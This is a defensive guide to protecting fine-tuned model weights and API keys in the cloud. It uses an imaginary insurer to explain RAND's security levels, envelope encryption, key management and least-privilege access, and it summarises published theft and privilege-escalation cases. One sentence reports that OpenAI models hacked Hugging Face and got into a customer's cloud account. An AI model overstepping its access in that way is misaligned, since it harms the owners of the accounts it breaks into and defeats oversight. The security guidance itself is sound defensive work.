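# Securing AI model files and API keys in the cloud, and judging a model vendor's security

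## What needs protecting in a cloud AI deployment, and from whom

Cloud AI security is the protection of AI models, and of the credentials that give access to them, on computers that an organisation rents from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. An organisation can host a model itself and keep the model's files in its own cloud account. Or it can send questions over the internet to a model that another company runs, and identify itself with an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it use the service and charge the owner's account. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another.) Many organisations do both, so they have both model files and API keys that are worth stealing.

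The deployer is the organisation that uses a model, whether it hosts the model itself or calls someone else's. The vendor is the outside company that runs a model, or a service built around one, for the deployer.

### An example deployment

Larkfield is an imaginary insurance company that uses AI to summarise claims letters and suggest whether to pay, ask for more papers or send an assessor. It fine-tuned a general-purpose model, which means it trained the model further on several years of its own claims. The resulting model has 70 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training. These numbers, also called the model weights, take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who copies them can run the model on rented hardware without Larkfield's permission.

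Besides its weights, a model needs a configuration file, a tokenizer that cuts text into the pieces the model works on, and a serving image, the packaged software that loads the weights and answers requests. Some teams store the result of fine-tuning as an adapter, a much smaller file of changes to apply to the original model. A model artifact is any stored file that a model needs to run, including the weights. Larkfield keeps its artifacts in object storage, a cloud service that holds files in containers called buckets and sends them over the network to any caller with permission.

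Larkfield's own model handles English well but Portuguese badly. For letters in languages other than English, the company calls a vendor's model with an API key the vendor issued.

A cloud grants permissions to identities. Each employee has an identity, and a running program can have one too, called a workload identity. Larkfield's administrators attach to each identity a list of the actions it may take and the files it may take them on. Under the rule of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, so the serving program can read the model bucket but can't write to it. A caller proves its identity with a credential. An employee uses a password and a second factor, while a program uses either a key file that stays valid for months or a token that expires within hours. The vendor's API key is the simplest of these credentials, because the vendor checks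 only the key and nothing else about the sender unless somebody has added restrictions.

### One release and one request

Encryption protects a file while it is stored on a disk or sent over a network. In ordinary operation, though, a processor cannot compute with encrypted weights, and a vendor has to read a key to check it. Readable copies therefore always exist somewhere, and a thief looks for those copies.

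When training of a new version of Larkfield's model ends, the weights are readable in the memory and on the disks of a group of rented machines, usually next to several checkpoints (snapshots the training program saves in case of a crash). The program uploads the files to the bucket. The storage service encrypts them on its disks but decrypts them for every caller with read permission. This encryption therefore gives no protection against a thief who has taken over an identity with that permission, unless the caller also needs a separate permission to use the encryption key. An engineer then copies the new version to a test machine to try it on old claims. Once she approves it, four serving machines fetch it, write it to local disk so they can restart quickly, and load it into the memory of their accelerators, the chips that run the model. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory cannot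 hold the 140 gigabytes of weights, so each machine splits them across at least two.

That makes eleven copies, not counting backups and the previous version that Larkfield keeps to fall back on: one on the training disk, one in the bucket, one on the test machine, four on the servers' disks and four in accelerator memory. Somebody with the right access can read any of them.

When a claims handler pastes in a letter in Portuguese, the application needs the API key to ask the vendor's model for a translation. Ideally, it fetches the key from a secret store, a service that keeps passwords and API keys encrypted, controls who may read them and logs each read. Sometimes the key is instead in an environment variable, a setting that the hosting platform passes to a program when it starts, and which the platform's administrators can often read too. Either way, the key is readable in the program's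 memory. The program puts the key in the request, which is encrypted in transit, and the vendor's server decrypts the request and reads the key. If Larkfield sends its traffic through an AI gateway, a proxy that holds the keys for several vendors and forwards requests to them, the key is readable there too. Unplanned copies can also exist in a log that records whole requests, on a developer's laptop, or in a code repository where someone once pasted the key for a test.

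When the translation comes back, the application passes it to one of the four serving machines, where the weights have been readable since start-up. The handler gets her summary without touching the weights or the key.

Environment variables have proved to be a weak spot. At least 14 platforms on which programmers build and host AI applications reported security incidents between October and the first days of November 2026, according to a count by the security firm Wiz cited in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Public accounts describe attackers targeting environment variables, especially the AI model keys stored in them, though Wiz found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to attribute the incidents to one group. Fireworks AI, one of the platforms, said that an intruder had used internal credentials to reach the variables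 of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts, but that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. If that is right, a customer there could have had a key stolen but not its model weights.

### Who has to protect what

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* sets out how Amazon Web Services divides security work with its customers. Amazon protects the buildings, hardware, network and software that run its services, which it calls security "of" the cloud. The customer is responsible for what it puts there and how it sets it up, which Amazon calls security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. On a rented virtual machine, such as Larkfield's serving machines, the customer patches the operating system and configures the firewall. For object storage, Amazon runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer chooses the encryption options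 and sets the permissions, so Larkfield is responsible if anyone on the internet can read its bucket.

For AI, Microsoft describes three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application that calls it, and the way people use it. According to a Microsoft e-book, a customer that brings its own model to rented infrastructure manages that model's security. When the customer buys the model as a service, the provider typically secures the hosting environment, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*. Larkfield does both. It has no vendor weights to guard, but it still has to protect the key, decide who may use the service and choose what data to send.

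Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished AI products and build custom models only if they have deep expertise. This is reasonable advice for a small team, though Microsoft has a commercial interest in it because it sells such products. A deployer that hands a duty to a provider still has to check, largely from documents, that the provider carries it out. AWS, for example, points customers to its control and compliance documentation for their own evaluations.

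### Copying, altering and spending

Copying a model is hard to undo. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that an attacker who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it, free of the owner's monitoring and restrictions. The architecture is even harder to keep secret, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights. Those who want a copy are rivals who want to avoid paying for the training, states that want the capability, and extortionists who threaten to publish the model. For Larkfield, a stolen model could also leak customer data, because a model fine-tuned on claims letters can sometimes reproduce parts of them.

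An attacker who wants to alter the model needs write access somewhere along the release path, but may not need to read the weights. A fraud ring would want the model to always recommend paying claims from certain garages, while a saboteur might only want it to work badly. If the serving software uses a file format that can run code on loading, someone with no interest in insurance could hide malicious code in a model file and take over the machine.

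Ordinary criminals use other people's keys to run models at the owners' expense or to resell the access, a practice called LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that it costs victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in cloud bills, and Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) puts the worst of the attacks that Google's researchers described at up to $1 million. The attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key. An attacker who steals the cloud identities that protect Larkfield's weights can therefore also run up charges on its account.

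If Larkfield's model server is open to the internet, an attacker can use its accelerators at Larkfield's expense without having a key or taking the weights. Symantec set up a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them reconnaissance of model endpoints, attempts with stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the targets of such attacks include self-hosted model servers that owners left open by default and gateways in front of paid accounts.

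Insiders and suppliers could cause any of the three harms because they start with some access. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group of outsiders had been able to use Mythos, a restricted model from the AI company Anthropic, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The report did not describe a theft of the model's weights.

Recent public reports cover spending more than the theft of weights, but that doesn't mean nobody steals weights. Spending shows up on an invoice, while a copied file may leave no trace that anyone looks at. Many national security experts interviewed by RAND said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. The firms that count incidents (Wiz, Google, Symantec) also sell security products and get their data mainly from their own customers, investigations and decoys.

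### RAND's attackers and security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. Attackers have already used most of them. Many apply to Larkfield as it stands, such as an exposed credential, a wrongly set permission, a compromised software library or a bribed engineer. The copy on the test machine fits RAND's entry for additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. An insurer can ignore some of the others, such as a military takeover of the premises.

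RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), each able to do everything the class below it can. Experts scored, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5, how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND used these scores to help design five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. It first assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector the measure blocks, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so defences against them matter only to organisations that expect states to target their models.

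*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of the five classes. The table below lists them with a few of the measures RAND attached to each level in 2024. A key management service (KMS) is a cloud service that holds encryption keys and uses them on request without releasing them. Confidential computing means running a program in hardware-protected memory that the cloud operator's software cannot read.

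| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it | Some of what the level adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Access control, an access log, best-effort encryption |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a KMS, monitoring of copies |
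| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and real access | SL3 | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by more than one person, anomaly detection |
| OC4: standard operations of leading state-level groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing |
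| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The table's scores are less exact than they look, since RAND calls them a rough centre of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level, and this gap matters to ordinary companies.

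The classes also measure attackers by number of people and budget, which suits software agents poorly. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models that had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

RAND wrote for companies that build the most advanced models, whose weights run to terabytes. It assumed that files of that size are easier to monitor and harder to steal. Larkfield's files are smaller, so their size protects them less. At one gigabit per second, an attacker could copy 140 gigabytes in about nineteen minutes.

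### What RAND added in 2026

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems of any type, including those of a company like Larkfield. An accompanying tool recommends controls based on the user's answers about their system. The guide covers four phases: design, development, deployment and operation. It also covers API keys, which were not the focus of the 2024 levels. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* calls for keeping these keys encrypted in a secret manager and giving each cloud user the minimum permissions.

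RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls by how much risk each might remove, using a weighted sum of the published threats it addresses. RAND offers the ranking only as a starting point. Its short list for model weights in deployment has six controls, all concerning access, storage or encryption. The instruction to verify weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures, which can detect changes to a file, appears only in the full table of controls. A deployer who uses only the short list will have a fair amount of protection against copying but may never check whether someone has swapped the file.

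### Choosing a level

RAND leaves the choice of security level to each organisation. To choose, the organisation considers each asset separately and asks how much harm its loss would cause, who would gain from it, and which attacker class those people belong to. The level can differ between assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its research techniques at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

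The plausible thieves of Larkfield's fine-tuned weights are an opportunist, an extortion gang and a departing employee. An intelligence service is unlikely to spend $10 million on a model that reads claims letters. That puts the attackers in OC2 and OC3. Larkfield therefore implements SL2 in full, since RAND advises organisations to complete one level before spending on the next. It then adds the SL3 measures against insiders: few people with read access to the weights, a second person's approval for sensitive access, and automatic alerts on unusual reads. Larkfield should not claim SL3, because the full level also requires an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers and attack exercises by an elite outside team.

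The API key fits the levels less neatly, because RAND wrote them for weights and set aside the misuse of legitimate APIs, but the attacker classes are still useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who rated exposed credentials and misconfigurations as feasible routes even for amateurs. The experts were judging the theft of research techniques, but an exposed key is no harder to use for free computing. Larkfield's key therefore needs basic protection whatever level the company picks for the model.

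Suppose Larkfield drops its fine-tuned model and serves an open-weight one, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. RAND excludes such models from its framework, reasoning that securing particular copies has no value once the model is public. Larkfield can stop tracking copies and loosen read access to the bucket, but it still has to restrict who can write to it. A fraud ring that swaps the file gets the same crooked recommendations whether or not the original was secret, and the file now comes from outside, which gives an attacker one more place to tamper with it. RAND's 2024 study doesn't cover model integrity, so a security level alone doesn't show how well a deployer has protected against tampering. If Larkfield instead kept a public model as its base and stored its own fine-tuning as an adapter, only the adapter would need to stay secret, but Larkfield would have to check both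 files before loading them.

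## Encrypting model files and managing the encryption keys

Encrypting Larkfield's 140-gigabyte model file leaves the company with only a 32-byte key to keep secret, but it still has to store that key somewhere. A key saved beside the file would protect nothing, and a key on an engineer's laptop could leak or get lost. Envelope encryption addresses this with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key, which stays inside a key management service (KMS), encrypts the data key.

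### Encrypting and loading one release

When a new version of the model is ready, Larkfield's release program follows the pattern in AWS's *GenerateDataKey*:

1. It asks the KMS for a data key and names the master key to use. The KMS generates 32 random bytes and returns them in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under the master key. The encrypted form is known as the wrapped key.
2. It encrypts the model file on its own machine with the readable data key.
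3. It erases the readable data key from memory.
4. It uploads the encrypted file and the wrapped key to the bucket together.

To load the model, a serving machine downloads the encrypted file and the wrapped data key, then sends the wrapped key to the KMS. The KMS checks that the machine's identity has permission to decrypt, unwraps the data key and returns it. The machine then decrypts the file, loads the weights and erases the data key. The master key stays in the KMS because, as AWS's *Generate data keys* points out, nobody can download it. A thief who copies the whole bucket, including the wrapped key, still needs the KMS to unwrap that key. Larkfield can deny the permission, and the request appears in a log.

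The readable data key is the weak point because anyone who obtains it can decrypt a stolen copy of the file offline, even if Larkfield later changes the permissions. A KMS can also return the data key in a form that only a machine with verified software can open. The section on protecting a running model explains this option.

Larkfield can also attach a label to the data key, such as "claims model, version 7". AWS calls this label the encryption context, and its KMS won't unwrap the key unless the caller supplies exactly the same label, including capitalization. If an attacker with write access to the bucket replaces version 7 with version 6 and its wrapped key, the servers will still supply the version 7 label, and the KMS will reject the request. AWS warns against putting anything secret in the label, because it can appear in logs as readable text. The logged labels also help Larkfield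 spot unexpected requests. Each download of the model needs one unwrap request, so a rollout to four servers should leave four entries for version 7, and Larkfield should investigate any extra ones.

### Why the file has to be split

The release program can't send the whole file to the KMS, because AWS limits a direct encryption request to 4 kilobytes. Encrypting the model in pieces that small would take about 34 million requests.

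The cipher has a limit of its own. AES-GCM, the most widely used cipher for this job, takes four inputs and produces two outputs:

(C, T) = AES-GCM(K, N, A, P)

K is the key, and P is the plaintext, here a piece of the model. N is the nonce, a number that must be used only once (AWS calls it an initialization vector). A is associated data, which stays readable. C is the encrypted result, and T is an authentication tag, a short checksum over C and A that nobody can compute without the key. When a program decrypts the data, it computes the tag again and rejects the data if the new tag differs from T.

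AES-GCM encrypts plaintext in 16-byte blocks and numbers them with a 32-bit counter, which allows 2³² − 2 blocks per message. That is 2³⁶ − 32 bytes, or just under 64 GiB (68.7 gigabytes). Smith (2017), in *RFC Errata*, derived the same limit from the formula in the US government's standard and corrected an internet specification that set it one byte too high. Larkfield's file is more than twice this limit, so it needs at least three messages.

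In practice the pieces should be much smaller. A program shouldn't use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, so it would have to hold an entire 64 GiB message before using any of it. If Larkfield chooses chunks of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes), its 140-billion-byte file becomes 2,087 chunks, the last about 11 megabytes long. A 16-byte tag for each chunk adds only 33 kilobytes to the file. The AWS Encryption SDK, a library that does this work for the programmer, uses 4-kilobyte chunks by default. That would split the same file into about 34 million chunks, with nearly 550 megabytes of tags.

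When the file is split, each tag verifies only the contents of its own chunk, not the chunk's position. An attacker with write access could therefore swap two chunks or cut off the end of the file, and every remaining tag would still be correct.

The remedy is to make each chunk's position part of the calculation. Google's encryption library, Tink, does this with a 12-byte nonce. According to a comment in Google's code, the nonce consists of a prefix that stays the same for the whole file, a 32-bit chunk number, and a final marker that is 1 for the last chunk and 0 for all others. The loading program works out the nonce for each position. If it finds chunk 900 in position 12, it uses the nonce for position 12 and the tag check fails. If someone has deleted the last chunk, 2,087, the program treats chunk 2,086 as the last and sets its marker to 1. The release program had set that marker to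 0, so this check fails too. An attacker also can't insert a chunk from another encrypted file, according to Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)*. The encryption hides everything about the plaintext except its length, which is enough for an observer to guess that the model has about 70 billion parameters.

Some organisations can't use structured nonces like these because they have to follow FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic products. *Random-Access AEAD for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption*, by Fábrega, Len and colleagues, describes a scheme for them, designed with the data company Snowflake. It picks each nonce at random and puts the chunk number and the last-chunk marker in the associated data. The tag covers the associated data, so the same attacks fail. With plain AES-GCM and random nonces, one key is safe for about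 four billion encryptions before the chance of a repeated nonce exceeds the government's limit. One release of Larkfield's model takes 2,087 encryptions.

According to a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), which studies long-term questions about internet protocols, a program can safely use the same AES-GCM key and nonce together only once. If it encrypts two different chunks with the same pair, an attacker can combine the results to learn how the chunks differ, and can then forge tags. Larkfield could make this mistake by restarting a crashed encryption job with the old data key and nonce prefix after someone had changed the weights. The release program should therefore request a new data key for every run. For the same reason, Larkfield can't safely replace a single chunk of an encrypted file and keep the rest, but this matters little because it replaces the whole file with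 each release anyway.

A correct tag shows only that whoever wrote the file had the data key. If someone with permission to request data keys encrypts a sabotaged model, it passes every check. A hijacked serving machine receives the data key at load time, so only its lack of write access to the bucket prevents it from doing the same. Fábrega and colleagues also note that AES-GCM does not commit to a single key, so a dishonest writer can build one encrypted file that opens correctly under two different keys with different contents. The AWS Encryption SDK prevents this by default. Proving who produced a model requires a digital signature, which a later section covers.

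NIST, the US standards agency, is revising the AES-GCM standard. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announced that the revision will drop tags shorter than 96 bits and proposed a wider variant of the cipher, but NIST had not yet written a draft. Larkfield's 128-bit tags would remain valid.

### Who holds the master key

The cloud provider can hold and manage the master key. Alternatively, the customer can create and control the key in the provider's KMS, or keep the key in a store outside the provider's cloud. The file is encrypted the same way in all three cases.

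| Master key | Who can decrypt | Who can cut off access | What the customer sees in logs | What an outage does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | The provider's service, on behalf of any caller with read permission | The provider. The customer can only change read permissions or delete the file | Nothing about use of the key | Loading stops until the provider repairs its key service |
| Customer-managed, in the provider's KMS | Identities and services the customer has authorised | The customer | Each request to use the key | As above. Loading also stops if the customer disables the key or gets a permission wrong |
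| Externally held | The same, as long as the outside key store answers | The customer, without relying on the provider's KMS | Requests that reach the customer's own key store | A fault in the outside store or the connection to it also stops loading |

An outage affects servers that are already running less than the table suggests. If Larkfield hosts the model on its own rented machines, they already have the weights in memory and keep answering requests. The outage becomes a problem when Larkfield has to add a server or replace a broken one.

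A vendor may still be able to read a customer's content when the customer holds the encryption key. OpenAI lets some business customers encrypt the content it stores for them with a master key held in the customer's own cloud account or in a store outside it. The master key never enters OpenAI's systems, but the customer has to give OpenAI permission to use it. When OpenAI needs the content, it requests the data key and decrypts the content. The customer can see each request and can withdraw permission later, but until then OpenAI can read the content. OpenAI offers the feature only to Enterprise and Edu workspaces with a named account representative, and some functions don't work with it, including any still in beta.

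Keeping a key in an outside store can also reduce availability. According to Google Cloud's *CMEK*, Google has no control over whether the key is available and rejects requests when it isn't. Access can take up to ten more minutes to return after the key comes back.

For Larkfield, a customer-managed key in the provider's KMS is the sensible choice. Unlike a provider-managed key, it gives the company a log of the key's use and a way to cut off access. An externally held key mainly helps a company that wants to be able to shut out its own cloud provider, and Larkfield's provider is unlikely to steal its files.

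### What managed AI services encrypt by default

Many deployers never write a release program because they fine-tune and run their models on a cloud's managed AI service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft encrypt models stored on these services by default, using their own keys. Customers who want to control the key have to set that up, and the results differ in ways that matter in an emergency.

On Amazon Bedrock, customers can neither see the default keys nor audit their use, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*. If a customer chooses its own key, Bedrock creates a grant (permission to use that key) that lasts as long as the model is in use. Shorter grants cover single jobs such as copying the model. AWS recommends a condition that makes the key usable only through Bedrock, and it shows how to limit roles that only run the model to decrypt permission. For open-weight models that a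 customer imports, AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* describes the customer's key as a second layer on top of Amazon's.

Google Cloud's Agent Platform, its managed service for building and running models, can use customer keys to encrypt uploaded model files, the files behind a running model and the disks of training machines. These keys don't cover data in memory or metadata such as a job's name. Google doesn't offer them for tuning on its TPU chips, and the only ready-made tuning pipelines it lists as supporting them are those for BERT, T5 and image generation models. Other Google products must be configured separately, so a customer who protects a model on the platform may still have an older copy in a storage bucket encrypted with Google's default key.

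Microsoft requires customers who use their own encryption keys to keep them in its Key Vault service. An edition of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* from around 2024 describes Microsoft-managed keys as the default, and according to more recent instructions for Foundry, its current AI platform, customers who want to use their own keys still have to make the switch themselves. Even with a customer key in place, Microsoft encrypts the operating-system disk with its own key when a customer fine-tunes a model on Azure's serverless machines.

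The three services also react differently when a customer takes its key away. Google automatically removes a running model from service if the customer disables the key. Amazon says that Bedrock can no longer access the model. On Azure OpenAI, at least in that edition of around 2024, the customer could no longer fine-tune or deploy models, but fine-tuned models already in service kept answering requests until someone deleted the deployment. If Larkfield disabled its key during a break-in, an intruder with a stolen identity might still be able to use a model running on Azure. On Google's service, an administrator who disabled the wrong key would take the claims department's model offline. Larkfield could test this on an unimportant model to learn what to expect before an emergency.

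### Rotating and destroying keys

Security policies often require a company to rotate its keys, which means replacing them at set intervals. According to both AWS and Microsoft, rotating a master key does not re-encrypt the data. AWS also says that rotation does not replace the data keys or do anything about a compromised data key.

Suppose Larkfield rotates its master key in January and learns in February that a thief took the data key for version 7 the previous autumn. The rotation didn't change the data key, so the stolen key still decrypts the file. To protect the copy in the bucket, Larkfield has to request a new data key, encrypt all 2,087 chunks again, and delete the old file and its backups. These steps don't protect any copy of the encrypted file that the thief has already taken.

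Rotation limits how many data keys depend on one version of the master key. Larkfield can also unwrap an old data key and wrap it again under a new master key, which is quick because only the data key is re-encrypted. This is worth doing before retiring a master key. When a customer switches to a new key, AWS's *Rotate keys manually* advises leaving the old one enabled, since the KMS needs it to decrypt anything encrypted under it.

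Moving a serving machine's encrypted disk to another key takes more work. An administrator copies a snapshot of the disk and selects the new key for the copy. In the procedure AWS describes, the administrator then attaches a new volume to a new machine, puts that machine into production and retires the old one. If Larkfield skips these steps, the cached copies of the model on its four servers stay encrypted under the old key.

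Destroying a master key makes every data key wrapped under it useless, so the files those data keys encrypted can no longer be read. This is a quick way to delete data from backups that are hard to find, but it can also mean losing a model, because the provider can't restore the file without the key. Microsoft therefore requires customers who bring their own keys to turn on soft delete, which keeps a deleted key recoverable for a time, and a setting that stops anyone from purging the key early.

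Using one master key for everything would be a poor choice. If Larkfield encrypted its models and its claims archive with the same key, destroying that key to make the models unreadable would also lose the archive. Destroying a key also does not affect unencrypted copies. Of the eleven copies of Larkfield's model, the four in accelerator memory would survive, as would any copy an engineer had saved unencrypted to the test machine.

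### What "encrypted at rest" stops

RAND calls for encrypting weights both in storage and in transit. The usual method in transit is TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. The two ends agree on temporary keys for each connection, so someone who records the traffic between the bucket and a server can't read it. If the release program has already encrypted the file, both layers of encryption protect it in transit. TLS protects the file only until it reaches the receiving machine.

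Vendors and cloud services often say that they encrypt data at rest. How much this protects the data depends on who is trying to get it.

Someone who steals a disk from a data centre cannot read its contents, because the master key is stored elsewhere. This is true for all three types of master key. Default encryption handles this threat best, but a cloud model is unlikely to be stolen this way.

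If Larkfield accidentally opens its bucket to the internet and relies on the provider's default key, the storage service decrypts the model for anyone who requests it. With a customer-managed key, an anonymous visitor has no permission to use the key, so the download fails. If Larkfield encrypts the file before uploading it, the visitor can download the 140-gigabyte file but cannot read it.

**If a thief steals an identity with decrypt permission**, none of the three types of master key protects the model, because the request is valid and the KMS unwraps the data key. Encryption also didn't protect the stored variables in the breach of the hosting platform Railway, as the section on storing API keys explains. With a customer-managed key, the theft at least leaves a log entry, and Larkfield can cut off the identity before the thief takes the next release, though it can't undo the theft of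 the current version. Larkfield's best protection is to let very few identities decrypt the model.

**A malicious administrator.** An administrator who controls both the bucket and the key can grant herself access. Google Cloud recommends keeping keys in a separate project from the AI work, so that different people can run the two. Larkfield's storage administrator could then copy the encrypted file but not unwrap its key, and the key administrator could use the key but not fetch the file. This separation fails if one person controls both projects, as the head of a small cloud team often does. It also does little to stop an administrator at the cloud provider who can access a running server's memory.

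Even without reading the model files, a key administrator can make every copy of the model encrypted under a master key unusable by deleting that key, and could demand money to restore access. Larkfield should require a second person's approval to delete a key, set an alert for any deletion attempt, and keep a backup of the model encrypted under a different master key that the same administrator cannot access.

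## Controlling who can read model files

Encryption doesn't protect model files from an attacker who controls an identity that can decrypt them. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), attackers exploited a weakness in identity, such as a stolen credential or an employee tricked over the phone, to get into 83% of the cloud incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in the second half of 2025. In Google's separate figures for break-ins on its own cloud, vulnerable software (44.5%) was a more common entry point than weak or missing credentials (27.2%). Both kinds of attack put Larkfield's model files at risk in the same way, because an attacker who takes over a program can use its identity to read everything that program may read.

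Extortionists have already stolen a healthcare organisation's proprietary AI model and drug research and demanded money not to make them public, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The original source is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) describes a similar theft of source code, prompts, model scripts and secrets from a company that generates media with AI.

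Neither news account explains how the attackers reached the healthcare model, so the accounts don't show which control would have stopped the theft. The case does show that extortionists will take a model from a company that, like Larkfield, is outside the AI industry. If one identity at Larkfield could read both the claims archive and the model, a thief who stole that identity's credentials could threaten to publish both.

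### An access plan for Larkfield

The plan below gives each program and each group of people only the access it needs. The bucket holds only encrypted releases. The training data and the original general-purpose model are stored elsewhere.

| Identity | Read from the model bucket | Write to the model bucket | Use of the master key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | Nothing | Nothing. It saves its results on the training disk | None |
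| Release process | Nothing | New versions only, without replacing old ones | Request new data keys |
| Serving program | The approved version | Nothing | Unwrap that version's data key |
| Test machine | The version under test, until the test ends | Nothing | Unwrap that version's data key, until the test ends |
| Engineers | Nothing, unless a colleague approves | Nothing | None, unless a colleague approves |
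| Storage administrator | File names and sizes | Settings. Deleting a file takes a second person | None |
| Key administrator | Nothing | Nothing | Change who may use the key, but not decrypt with it |

The training job runs the most experimental code in the company, with many outside software libraries, so the plan gives it no access to finished models. The release process collects the new weights from the training disk, encrypts them and uploads them. It must handle the new weights unencrypted, whatever its permissions, but it can't unwrap the data keys of older versions. An attacker who hijacks the release process could steal one release or upload a sabotaged one.

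Engineers have no standing access because they seldom need the file itself. In the first section, an engineer copied the new version to a test machine. Under the plan, the test machine fetches the model with its own identity, and the engineer sends the model old claims and reads its answers. She also can't have administrator rights on that machine, or she could copy the weights from its disk.

### Two barriers, and the roles that remove both

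To load the model, a serving machine needs one permission to download the file and another to unwrap the data key. A thief needs both, because the bucket holds the encrypted file and the wrapped key, and the file is unreadable until the key is unwrapped. Different administrators grant the two permissions, so if one of them accidentally opens the bucket to the whole company, people still can't read the file without permission to unwrap the key.

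This works only if callers need the key permission themselves, as they do at Larkfield. A company that leaves encryption to the storage service can test this by trying to download a file with an identity that has read permission but no key permission. If the downloaded weights are readable, read permission is the only barrier protecting them.

One over-broad role can give its holder access to both the bucket and the key. The obvious example is a role that allows every action on everything in the project, which a busy team might give a new colleague so that she is never blocked. A role that lets its holder edit permissions is as dangerous, because she can grant herself the rest. A role that lets its holder start programs under other identities is harder to spot. She can start a machine under the serving program's identity and have it fetch and decrypt the model for her. Her role's permissions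 may not mention the bucket or the key, so a search for people who can read the model could miss her.

The same goes for a token that grants too much access. A later section describes one that leaked and gave access to about a thousand private models.

Google Cloud reports an attack that gained privileges in this way. The attackers compromised a developer's machine through the software supply chain, used a language model to help search for credentials, and had full administrator access to the victim's cloud in less than 72 hours. They exploited a trust relationship between the cloud and the outside service that built and released the company's software. This lets the build service exchange a signed token for a cloud identity without a long-lived password. That is good practice, but the cloud identity still needs narrow permissions. Larkfield's release process should be able to upload a model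 and request a data key. If it can also create roles, anyone who controls the build can become an administrator.

Attackers can also steal short-lived tokens. The criminal group UNC6780 uses malware that extracts tokens from the memory of machines running GitHub's build service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. An attacker who steals a token that expires in an hour still has plenty of time to upload a sabotaged model.

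Permissions also pile up as people change jobs and projects end. Google Cloud advises regular audits and offers a tool that identifies excessive permissions. Old credentials are worth auditing too. In late 2025, an attacker in one of Mandiant's cases got in with AWS access keys that had probably first leaked in 2022.

### Privilege escalation in managed AI platforms

Privilege escalation means using a small permission to gain a larger one. Managed AI platforms are prone to it because they run customers' code, and that code needs an identity. If the platform supplies a powerful identity by default, anyone allowed to start a training job can use all of that identity's permissions.

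Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on Google's Vertex AI in *ModeLeak* (2024). In their first attack, they submitted a custom training job containing their own code. The code ran under an identity managed by Google's platform, which let them reach storage and databases across the project, far more than the person submitting the job was supposed to see.

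The second attack began with a model that contained malicious code. Once someone deployed it, the code gave the researchers access to the environment that served models, and from there they copied the project's other fine-tuned models, including adapters. An employee could unknowingly enable the same kind of theft by downloading a model from a public site and deploying it alongside the company's own. Google fixed both flaws after Unit 42 reported them.

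Amazon had the same underlying weakness, a default identity with too many permissions. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) found that SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, could create a default role with full access to all the storage buckets in an account. AWS has since narrowed the default permissions. Both findings come from firms that sell cloud security products. They describe what researchers managed to do, and neither includes evidence that criminals had done it first.

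If Larkfield moved its training to a managed platform, it should create a separate identity for each kind of job and assign it explicitly, so that no job runs under the platform's default identity. It should also limit who can assign the serving program's identity to a job. If the platform isolates projects properly, testing unfamiliar models in a separate project with no access to the claims model would contain an attack like Unit 42's second one.

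### Private network endpoints

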